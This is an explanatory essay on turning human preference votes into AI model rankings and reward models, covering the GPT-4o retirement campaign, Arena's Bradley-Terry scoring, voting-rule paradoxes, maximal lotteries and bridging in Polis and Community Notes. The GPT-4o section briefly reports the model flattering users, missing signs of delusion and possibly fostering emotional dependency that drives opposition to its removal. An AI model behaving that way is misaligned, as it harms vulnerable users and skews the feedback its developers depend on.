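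Current users are the easiest to reach, and they know the product, but they don't include people who left because they disliked it. Suppose 50 of 100 users approve of the product and 50 disapprove. If 20 of those who disapprove cancel their accounts, approval rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80), even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer who listens only to current users may therefore keep improving the product for the people it already suits.

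The public as a whole has a claim to be consulted when a model's behaviour affects people who don't use it. For example, a chatbot that gives false information about an election can affect voters who have never used it. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with local groups in Sri Lanka to test models on practical questions before the 2025 local elections, and found that most gave generic, irrelevant answers.

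For some behaviours, a few people bear most of the consequences. The Project's platform hosts a test of maternal health advice in three Indian languages, and 20 medical professionals reviewed its questions. It would make little sense to let a representative sample of ChatGPT users outvote those professionals, or the patients, on whether the advice is safe. But no group has a special claim to decide how many emojis a model uses, so current users seem a reasonable choice for that question.

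The choice of whose evaluations count, and how much, can determine the result, so developers should make it before they see the data. They can also publish the result for each population separately, which is easy once they know who gave each answer.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The hardest cases involve a small group that cares far more than anyone else. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no notice period. Many complained on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman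 had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some paying users liked its warmth and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the planned date. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

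The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. Only paying users had been promised access, so the share among people who could choose it was presumably higher. They also had to select it in place of the default. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. Even 0.1% may have been a large number of people. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000.

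Counting posts gives more weight to people who post more often. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. Lai warns that these people may not represent users who didn't post.

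Still, there were good reasons to listen to them. They described specific losses that OpenAI apparently hadn't expected from its own tests, and OpenAI credits their feedback with shaping GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Restoring GPT-4o as an option didn't force it on anyone else. Many complaints were about how OpenAI removed the model. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. A developer can address much of that objection with a notice period, without promising to keep every model forever.

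The main argument against giving in to the campaign is that GPT-4o may have been bad for some of the people who wanted it most. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company had also withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians reviewed difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. However, OpenAI defined what counted as undesirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across its mental-health tests.

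OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is close to the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o, but the company hasn't shown that the two groups are the same people.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a broken attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If this is right, developers who give extra weight to strong feelings would reward models for making users dependent on them. But people can also be attached to something that is good for them, and attachment can't explain the whole campaign. Among the posts in Wu's study that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its responses,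 and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count towards two of these.

The campaign was good evidence of what some users had lost, but it was poor evidence of how many had lost it and couldn't show whether they were better off with the model. OpenAI could have learned more by inviting a random sample of GPT-4o users to try GPT-5 before the switch and asking what they missed. Usage figures from before the switch wouldn't have helped, because GPT-4o was the default and people used it whether they loved it or had never thought about it. Once the model was optional, OpenAI knew who was choosing it. It could have asked a random sample of those users what they used it for, then checked how they were doing some months after the model was removed.

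Some GPT-4o supporters haven't given up. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that in October 2026 a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model so that people could run it themselves. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that users objected in similar terms the next month, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Each new model may be worse for some people, or people may dislike losing whichever model they are used to. A developer could find out by asking users who miss the old model to compare its responses with the new one's without knowing which is which. If they reliably prefer the old responses, there is something to fix in the new model. If they can't tell the difference, they may mainly need more time and more warning.

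## Turning votes into scores: what the standard method does with disagreement

The usual tool for turning pairwise votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a single score and predicts every vote from the difference between the two options' scores. The public leaderboard Arena uses it to rank AI models, and developers usually train reward models with it.

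### How Arena ranks models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, then took its present name in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes its blind voting. Users type any prompt and see responses from two unnamed models. They vote for the one they prefer, or press "tie" or "both are bad" if they can't choose. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

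If model A has score a and model B has score b, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a voter will choose A with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A computer then searches for the scores that make the votes people actually cast as likely as possible. With two options this is easy. On the question of whether it is wrong to eat meat, 60 of the 100 users choose the direct view (D) over the neutral survey (N), so D's lead has to be ln(60/40), or about 0.41, because the formula then gives 60%. To put scores on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, multiply them by about 174. D leads N by 70 Elo points.

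Arena originally used the Elo system, which adjusts the two models' ratings after each vote. It switched to fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes at once because this gives better statistical estimates. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that a score updated vote by vote never settles on a fixed value, even when there is a true score to find. Its advantage is that it adapts when voting patterns change.

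Users compare some pairs of models more often than others. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that the site may show new and leading models more frequently, and that it reweights the votes to correct for this. If users compared one pair 1,000 times and another 100 times, each vote on the second pair would count ten times as much. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that an improved version of this correction, introduced in July 2025, widened the margins of error and so produced more ties. The correction gives every pair of models equal total weight, but it does not adjust for people who vote more often than others.

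Arena also adds terms to the formula for things that sway voters. In 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons. Users in these comparisons tended to favour the response on the left, and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects along with the scores, so that neither raises a model's rank. It can also correct for length and formatting this way. When it first did so, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This correction is more debatable, since some users do want lists and headings, while nobody benefits from a response being on the left.

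A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena then gives both its rank and the range of ranks that the margins of error allow. For example, if two models are clearly better than a given model and five others are too close to it to rank above or below, that model could be anywhere from 3rd to 8th.

### From models to responses

Developers fit reward models with the same formula, but they score responses instead of models. For each comparison in the training data, the reward model scores both responses, and the penalty is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty, which is the same as making the votes as likely as possible.

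*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes these two uses. Arena estimates one number for each model, and a typical model appears in thousands of votes. A reward model has to predict scores for responses that nobody has judged, so it computes each score from the text. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models based on its users' votes.

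When people want different things, fitting these scores also settles the conflict between them, usually without anyone having decided how. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues object in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that the standard way of training on human feedback largely sidesteps the question of how to settle such conflicts. An and Du point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that such training can amount to a particular voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral.

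### Why the scores follow average win shares

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this voting rule in 18th-century France. An option's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. Halpern and colleagues give a theorem showing that Bradley-Terry scores rank the options in the same order as Borda scores if the votes cover every pair equally and each option can take any score. The theorem's central equation goes back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

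The proof starts with a small increase in one option's score. For each rival, the penalty changes at a rate equal to the share of votes the model predicts the option will win minus the share it actually wins. At the best-fitting scores, no small change reduces the total penalty, so these differences must add up to zero. Each option's average predicted win share therefore equals its average actual win share. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

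Second, an option with a higher score has a higher predicted win share against any given set of rivals. (Counting each option as tying with itself gives all options the same set of rivals and adds half a win to each option's predicted and actual totals.) So ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by predicted average win share, which equals their actual average.

If some pairs of models are compared more often than others, each model's average depends on which models it was compared with most often. Arena's reweighting removes that problem, but a model's score still depends on which other models are on the list.

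### A third response changes the winner

Suppose the developer adds a third response, N2, a reworded version of N that everyone finds slightly worse. The 60 users who prefer D now rank the responses D, N, N2, and the other 40 rank them N, N2, D. D still beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it is the majority winner (also called a Condorcet winner), the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes.

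D's average win share is 60%. N wins 40% of votes against D and 100% against N2, for an average of 70%. N2 wins 40% against D and none against N, for an average of 20%. With D's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for N and −1.24 for N2. D led N by 70 Elo points before N2 was added, but N now leads D by about 53, even though no user has changed their mind about D and N.

| Pair | Users who prefer the first | Share the fitted scores predict |
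|---|---|---|
| D and N | 60% | 42% |
| D and N2 | 60% | 78% |
| N and N2 | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets every pair wrong, even though all its averages are correct. For example, D's 42% and 78% average to the correct 60%. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses every user's opinion on every pair.

### Is the new winner a good compromise?

Suppose the third response had been a polite refusal to discuss ethics, and the users had ranked it where they ranked N2. Then 40 users would rather get no answer than a direct view, which suggests they strongly object to D. The 60 who prefer D would still rather have N than a refusal. N looks like a sensible compromise because it is everyone's first or second choice, while D is the last choice of 40 people.

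This is the main argument for Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring responses that are acceptable to many people over those backed by a narrower majority, and as ranking polarising responses lower. This is attractive for a chatbot with one default for everybody. The classic criticism is that the rule rewards blandness, because a distinctive response that many people love and many others hate can lose to one that hardly anyone objects to but hardly anyone would choose.

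The defenders have the better case with the refusal, because the order in which people rank three different responses is some evidence of how strongly they feel. Their argument fails with N2, because N2 adds only the fact that people prefer N to a worse-worded version of the same answer, which doesn't show how much anyone dislikes D. The rankings are identical in both cases, so no voting rule that uses only rankings can distinguish them, and the developer has to look at the responses themselves.

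### Clones and a proposed repair

A clone is an option nearly identical to another. Language models produce many clones because they often give the same answer to a prompt in different words. Leaderboards can have clones too, since one company may offer several similar models. Arena reduces their number by retiring some models when a newer one in the same series appears, though companies can also privately test several unreleased variants there.

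Adding a clone of a response can change which response wins, even if nobody prefers either copy to the other. Suppose the 100 users compare D, N and a joke that dodges the question. D beats N by 60 to 40 and the joke by 75 to 25, while N beats the joke by 90 to 10. D wins with an average of 67.5% against N's 65%. If the developer adds a second version of the joke that everyone likes as much as the first, D's average rises to 70% and N's to 73%. N now wins because it beats the joke by more than D does, and that comparison counts twice.

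*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard Bradley-Terry fitting has this weakness and proposes a repair that weights the responses. If all possible responses were points on a map, with similar ones close together, each response's weight would be the share of the map that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, so responses in crowded areas matter less.

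If D, N and the joke each cover a third of the map, a second joke next to the first shares the first joke's third, so the two jokes together count as much as the single joke did, and D wins again by 67.5% to 65%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that under their method, adding a close enough clone barely changes any score. If the responses are already spread evenly over the map, the weights are all equal and the method gives the same result as the standard one.

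They also tried it on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that focused on romance scored highest at first, but those that focused on art came first after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. With the weights, the scores hardly changed. The test used a single prompt and simulated readers, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

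The repair only partly corrects for N2. If D gets half the weight and N and N2 a quarter each, N still leads D, by about 18 Elo points instead of 53. The proof assumes that people like nearly identical responses nearly equally, so that votes between them split almost evenly, but in this example all 100 users choose N over N2. If they had split 50–50, N's average would have been 45%, and D would have won without any repair. Small changes in wording can matter to everyone, for example when one version contains an embarrassing typo, and the better version then gains points by beating the worse one.

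The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity, usually by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts. A response arguing that eating meat is wrong and one arguing that it is fine may share most of their words and end up close together. The method would then treat opposite opinions as partial copies of each other. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the repair saves developers from finding exact duplicates, but they have to decide when two responses count as close. They can at least check that decision by asking a sample of users whether pairs rated as similar give the same answer.

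### Taking the majority label first

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. D wins two contests, N wins one (against N2), and N2 wins none. D is back in first place, and N2 no longer affects the result.

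However, the rule would also put D first if D beat N by only 51 to 49 and those 49 users detested D. Borda's rule at least accounts for the size of each majority.

How far training moves towards the Copeland rule depends on how many people judge each pair. With one person per pair, the majority label is that person's vote, so nothing changes. Suppose instead that three randomly chosen users judge each pair, and that the developer repeats this many times. The majority of the three will choose D over N about 65% of the time, because taking a majority exaggerates the lead. D's average win share is then 65% and N's is 68%, so N still wins. With five users per pair, D's average is 68% and N's is 66%, so D wins. A developer who pays for five ratings instead of three, just to get cleaner data, could therefore change the winner.

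### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

So far, each response could have any score. A real reward model computes scores from a limited set of text features, so it can't change one response's score without also changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that, because of this constraint, a reward model can violate unanimity, a basic requirement for voting rules that Borda's rule always satisfies. Unanimity means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score.

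Their proof concerns linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A small example in the same spirit has four responses and two features:

| Response | Length | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Short, edited | Slightly below 0 | Slightly above 0 |

Sixty users care mainly about sources and mildly prefer longer responses. They rank the responses Long, Medium, Short edited, Short. The other 40 want brevity and ignore sources, so they rank them Short edited, Short, Medium, Long. All 100 prefer the edited version of Short to the original because it is slightly shorter and better sourced by the same amount.

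The reward model has to fit all the votes with two weights. Long beats Medium by 60 to 40 although their sources are equally good, so the weight on length must be positive. If the edit is small enough, the best fit gives a weight of about 0.20 to length and 0.10 to sources. The edited response then loses more for being shorter than it gains for its better sources, and it scores below the original. If the edit were larger, the unanimous votes for it would have more influence on the weights, and the edited response would correctly score above the original.

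*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) offers an intuition for why this happens. When people disagree about a pair, a large difference in scores brings a heavy penalty for every vote for the lower-scored option. Training therefore behaves as if the total of all score differences were limited. Pairs that are common, or whose features differ a lot, have the most influence on how that total is divided. A pair whose features differ only slightly has little influence, even if everyone agrees on which option is better.

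Misranking one pair of nearly identical responses would do little harm, but the weights apply to every response, and a language model trained on this reward would learn from them repeatedly. In the example, making a response longer and its sources worse by equal amounts always raises its score, even though all 100 users would dislike every such change.

Unanimity can still fail with more complex reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their weights. Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule for linear rewards that uses only the winner of each majority contest will sometimes violate unanimity.

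Researchers have proposed several remedies. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider only the responses that a linear model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choose the one that has won the most majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training method for linear rewards that produced fewer violations than Bradley-Terry on both synthetic and real data. Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the data instead. They prove that standard training of a linear model respects unanimity under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly and the differences are all the same size. In the example, this would mean adding comparisons between responses that differ as clearly in sources as they do in length.

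These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case, since many reward models learn their features during training instead of keeping them fixed. Large groups of users are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a model compares responses on each one. A response could then be worse on every principle and still get the higher reward. Developers who use such principles can easily test for this by collecting pairs in which one response is better on all of them and counting how often the reward model scores the other higher.

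### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to ask whether some better rule would avoid all these problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn people's rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no rule that works for every possible set of rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
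- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Borda's rule breaks the second condition. Adding N2 moved N above D, although everyone's opinion of D and N stayed the same. A rule that always follows one particular user's ranking, whatever the other 99 think, would satisfy the first two conditions but break the third.

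Deciding each pair by majority vote seems to meet all three, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose 35 users rank the direct view first, the neutral survey second and the joke third. Another 33 rank them survey, joke, direct view, and the remaining 32 rank them joke, direct view, survey. The direct view beats the survey by 67 to 33, the survey beats the joke by 68 to 32, and the joke beats the direct view by 65 to 35. Whichever response the developer picks, about two-thirds of users would prefer the same alternative.

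Under the Copeland rule, all three responses tie with one win each. If the developer adds a second, equally popular version of the joke, the survey beats both jokes and takes the lead. So the Copeland rule also breaks the second condition, even though it handled N2.

Arrow's theorem allows some rules to be better than others. A developer can give up the second condition and keep the other two, as Borda's rule does, and try to limit the damage by controlling which responses are included. The theorem also covers every possible set of rankings, including unlikely ones. An and Du note that guarantees in classical social choice theory typically concern the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed. If users' views of the meat responses run along a single line from most neutral to most direct, and each user likes a response less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes never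 form a cycle. The developer can check whether users' views fit this pattern by asking a few hundred users to rank all the responses.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings. If users also report how strongly they feel, other rules become possible, but the developer then has to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. The theorem also applies only to rules that produce a single collective ranking. Developers can instead choose at random among responses that beat each other in a circle, as in a method called maximal lotteries. They can also let users choose a setting, since the theorem doesn't require all 100 users to get the same response.

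## Choosing a rule that protects minorities and keeps disagreement visible

Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by average win share, but developers can use other rules. Some would stop the reworded survey N2 from deciding the meat question, some would give the 40 users who prefer the neutral survey (N) some influence, and some would produce more than one result. Each has a drawback, usually that it needs extra data or gives the majority a worse outcome.

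### Maximal lotteries

The majority margin of one response over another is the percentage of users who prefer it minus the percentage who prefer the other. The direct view (D) has a margin of 60 − 40 = 20 points over N and the same over N2. A lottery sets the probability that the model gives each response, and it is a maximal lottery if no response has a positive average margin against it. For the meat question, the maximal lottery picks D every time. Halpern and colleagues explain that a maximal lottery always picks the majority winner when there is one.

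When majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response in the cycle some chance of being chosen. In the earlier example with a joke as the third option, the direct view beat the survey by 34 points, the survey beat the joke by 36, and the joke beat the direct view by 30. The lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 36% for the direct view, 30% for the survey and 34% for the joke. Against this lottery, the direct view beats the survey by 34 points 30% of the time, loses to the joke by 30 points 34% of the time, and otherwise ties with itself, so its average margin is 10.2 − 10.2 = 0. The other two responses also average zero, so none of the three beats the lottery on average.

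A language model can write too many responses to list them all this way. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model against versions of itself, using a second model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The method doesn't score responses individually, so it doesn't have to force circular preferences into a ranking.

An exact duplicate only shares the original's probability, but a near-duplicate can change the result. Suppose D leads N by 51 to 49, and a rewording of N is added. If two of D's supporters prefer the rewording to D, and everyone else likes it exactly as much as N, it beats both and gets all the probability.

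This sensitivity is part of a larger problem. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with two responses, maximal lotteries and standard training both always choose the more popular one, however small its lead. Maximal lotteries prevent N2 from changing the winner, but the 40 users who prefer N still never get it.

### How much benefit a rule can lose

The main argument for maximal lotteries is about average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each response gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. They divide the highest average benefit of any response by the average benefit of the rule's choice. The rule's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. If the distortion is 3, users could be missing out on a response three times as good on average, even if the developer has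 unlimited votes.

How much benefit a rule can lose depends on how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. Gölz and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each user separately and multiply the difference in benefit between two responses by a number β. Someone who gets the full benefit from one response and none from the other picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5.

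With one comparison per user, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. Choosing the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score is worse. When choices are sharp, its distortion is at least about β, or twice as much, and it could be as high as the square of the figure for maximal lotteries.

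Some loss is unavoidable because votes can hide a minority that cares a lot. Suppose β is 5, and 20 of 100 users get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response. The other 80 get 0.1 from every response except A, which gives them nothing. The 20 nearly always vote for A, while the 80 have only a weak preference against it and vote for it 38% of the time. A and every other response therefore each win about half of their comparisons, so nobody can identify A from the votes. But A has an average benefit of 0.20 and each of the others only 0.08, so a rule choosing among many responses will probably pick one with an average benefit about 2.5 times lower than A's.

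The proof that maximal lotteries lose no more than this is short. By definition, a maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the response that has the highest average benefit. The curve that turns differences in benefit into votes is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4. Over the whole range from 0 to 1 it rises by only s − ½, where s is the probability of picking a response worth 1 over a response worth nothing. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to show that

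best average benefit / lottery's average benefit ≤ (β/4) / (s − ½).

For β = 5, this is 1.25 / 0.493, or 2.53. A Bradley-Terry score depends on how a response does against all the others. The proof therefore has to compare both the winner and the best response with the average response, so the factor appears twice.

In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the starting model. Maximal lotteries still have the same guarantee under this restriction, but the distortion of Bradley-Terry training can grow exponentially with β. For example, if most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes, the scores will fit those comparisons well and the others badly. The restriction then limits training to the responses with inaccurate scores.

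These are worst cases, and they don't measure how much benefit today's models lose. They also depend on each user giving very little information. If a developer could ask the same user about the same pair many times, the frequency of each answer would show how strongly that user felt, and the developer could avoid much of the loss without changing the rule.

### Giving each opinion its share

A developer who wants N to appear in proportion to its support can pick one of the 100 users at random and give that user's favourite response. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. On the meat question, it gives D 60% of the time and N 40%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A user's report matters only if that user is picked, and then an honest report gets them their favourite response.

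Random dictatorship gives each response as often as users favour it, but the people who get a response may not be the people who want it. If 60 of 100 users prefer response D and 40 prefer N, the 60 get D 60% of the time and the 40 get N 40% of the time, so on average 36 + 16 = 52 users get the response they prefer. If everyone got D, 60 would. Random dictatorship also ignores second choices, so it never picks a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their favourite. If one user in 100 wants the model to insult people, 1% of responses will be insults.

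The developer also has to know people's favourites, and pairwise votes may not reveal them. Suppose 50 users rank the direct view first, the survey second and the joke third, and another 50 have the opposite order. Every pairwise vote splits 50–50, and the survey is nobody's favourite. If the users were spread evenly over all six possible orders, every vote would still split 50–50, but the survey would be the favourite of a third of users.

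Pairwise votes limit how many users can have a given response as their favourite, because that number can't exceed the votes the response gets in its worst pair. In the circular example, the direct view gets 35 votes in its worst pair, the survey 33 and the joke 32. These limits add up to 100, so they must be the exact numbers of users with each favourite. In the 50–50 examples, every limit is 50, which leaves many possibilities. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are consistent with the votes and build a lottery close to them. They prove that the lottery gives each group at least some fraction of its proportional share and limits how much a group can gain by lying. Asking users directly for their favourite would be easier.

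### Adding benefits, multiplying them or limiting harm

A developer who knows how much each person benefits can still combine the numbers in more than one way. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 units with one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The total benefit is the same. Multiplying the benefits of one user from each half gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the equal response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the unequal one. A rule that multiplies everyone's benefits, known as Nash welfare, therefore picks the equal response, as does a rule based only on the worst-off user's benefit.

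Multiplying scores also makes one kind of exaggeration useless. If a user triples all of their scores, the product triples for every response and the ranking stays the same. A user can still cheat by giving a response they dislike a score close to zero, and an actual zero makes the whole product zero, so every user has a veto.

The result also depends on what counts as zero. If everyone in the example already gets 10 units from the rest of the product, the comparison becomes 12 × 12 = 144 against 13 × 11 = 143, nearly a tie. Adding the same amount to everyone's score wouldn't affect a comparison of totals.

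Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protecting people more directly, by maximising the total benefit while limiting how much any person or group may lose. On the meat question, suppose getting the preferred response is worth one point to each of the 60 who want D and three points to each of the 40 who want N, and compare each policy with tossing a coin between the two responses. If the policy is always to give N, each of the 60 loses half a point and each of the 40 gains one and a half, for a net gain of 30 points. If nobody may lose more than a quarter of a point, the best policy is to give N three times out of four, which reduces the net gain to 15 points.

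This shows the majority what it is giving up and why. But someone has to choose the limit, and the developer needs an estimate of each person's preferences. The proofs also assume that benefit is a weighted sum of known features.

### Bridging in Polis

Bridging means ranking options by the support they get across groups that usually disagree. Polis, an online consultation tool, does this with statements that participants submit. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements, and the software sorts those who vote alike into opinion groups. Anthropic used Polis to collect principles from the public for its Collective Constitutional AI project.

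According to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, the ranking is calculated by taking (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) for each group and multiplying the results. The added 1 and 2 give a value of ½ to a group that hasn't voted yet and stop a few early votes from producing extreme scores.

Suppose the 100 users form groups of 80 and 20, and everyone votes on two statements about how the model should behave:

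| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 2 | 78 | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Y | 52 | 14 | 66 | 53/82 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

X has more support overall, but Y ranks higher because most people in both groups accept it. Polis's makers intended even one small group that is united against a statement to be able to keep it from scoring highly.

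The formula also works for thumbs ratings. In the earlier example, 50 of the 60 D supporters also gave N a thumbs-up, and 25 of the 40 N supporters also gave D a thumbs-up. With the two sides as groups, N scores 0.80 and D scores 0.61.

Since the formula divides by all votes, a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. A GitHub user has suggested that a pass could count for half as much. Treating "I don't know" differently from "I object" would make sense for a developer, especially when statements are technical.

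### Bridging in Community Notes

Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, uses bridging without sorting people into groups. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A model then predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software estimates all of these from the ratings. Each viewpoint is a position on a line. Nobody labels the ends of the line, but they often correspond to political sides. The fit penalises large helpfulness scores more heavily than large viewpoint scores, so a note's helpfulness score stays low if shared viewpoints can explain its good ratings. In the basic version, X shows a note to everyone once its helpfulness score reaches about 0.40.

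Suppose the average rating is 0.3 and raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1. The first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0.2. Ignoring leniency and the penalties, the note has a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.4, so it fails. A second note that both camps rate 0.75 has a helpfulness of 0.45 and passes. If 90% of raters come from the first camp, the first note still fails, even though its average rating is 0.92.

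Notes that pass seem to reduce the spread of misleading posts. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Twitter (now X), found that people who saw notes selected this way were less likely to share the posts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts and estimated that a note reduces later reposts by 46%.

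But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) analysed 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Some notes were poor and many attracted too few ratings, so this figure doesn't show how often raters disagreed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that has often criticised X, looked at 283 misleading posts about US elections that had accurate notes written by volunteers. For 209 of these posts (74%), X wasn't showing the notes to all users.

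This suggests that bridging is better for finding changes developers can make than for finding everything that is wrong. Statements that fail to bridge may still describe real problems, so someone should read them.

### What bridging can get wrong

Bridging can favour bland statements. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should be helpful, so a statement saying so would score close to 1 but be useless to the developer. The developer can reduce this problem by accepting only statements that describe a specific behaviour. Showing the statements that divide people also helps. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes how Polis lets participants see which statements represent each of the other opinion groups.

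The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it had split the same 100 users into two groups of 50, with half of each statement's supporters in each group. X would score (40/52)² = 0.59 and Y (34/52)² = 0.43, so X would win even though no votes had changed. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect groups. A developer can try several reasonable groupings and be cautious about statements whose rank changes a lot.

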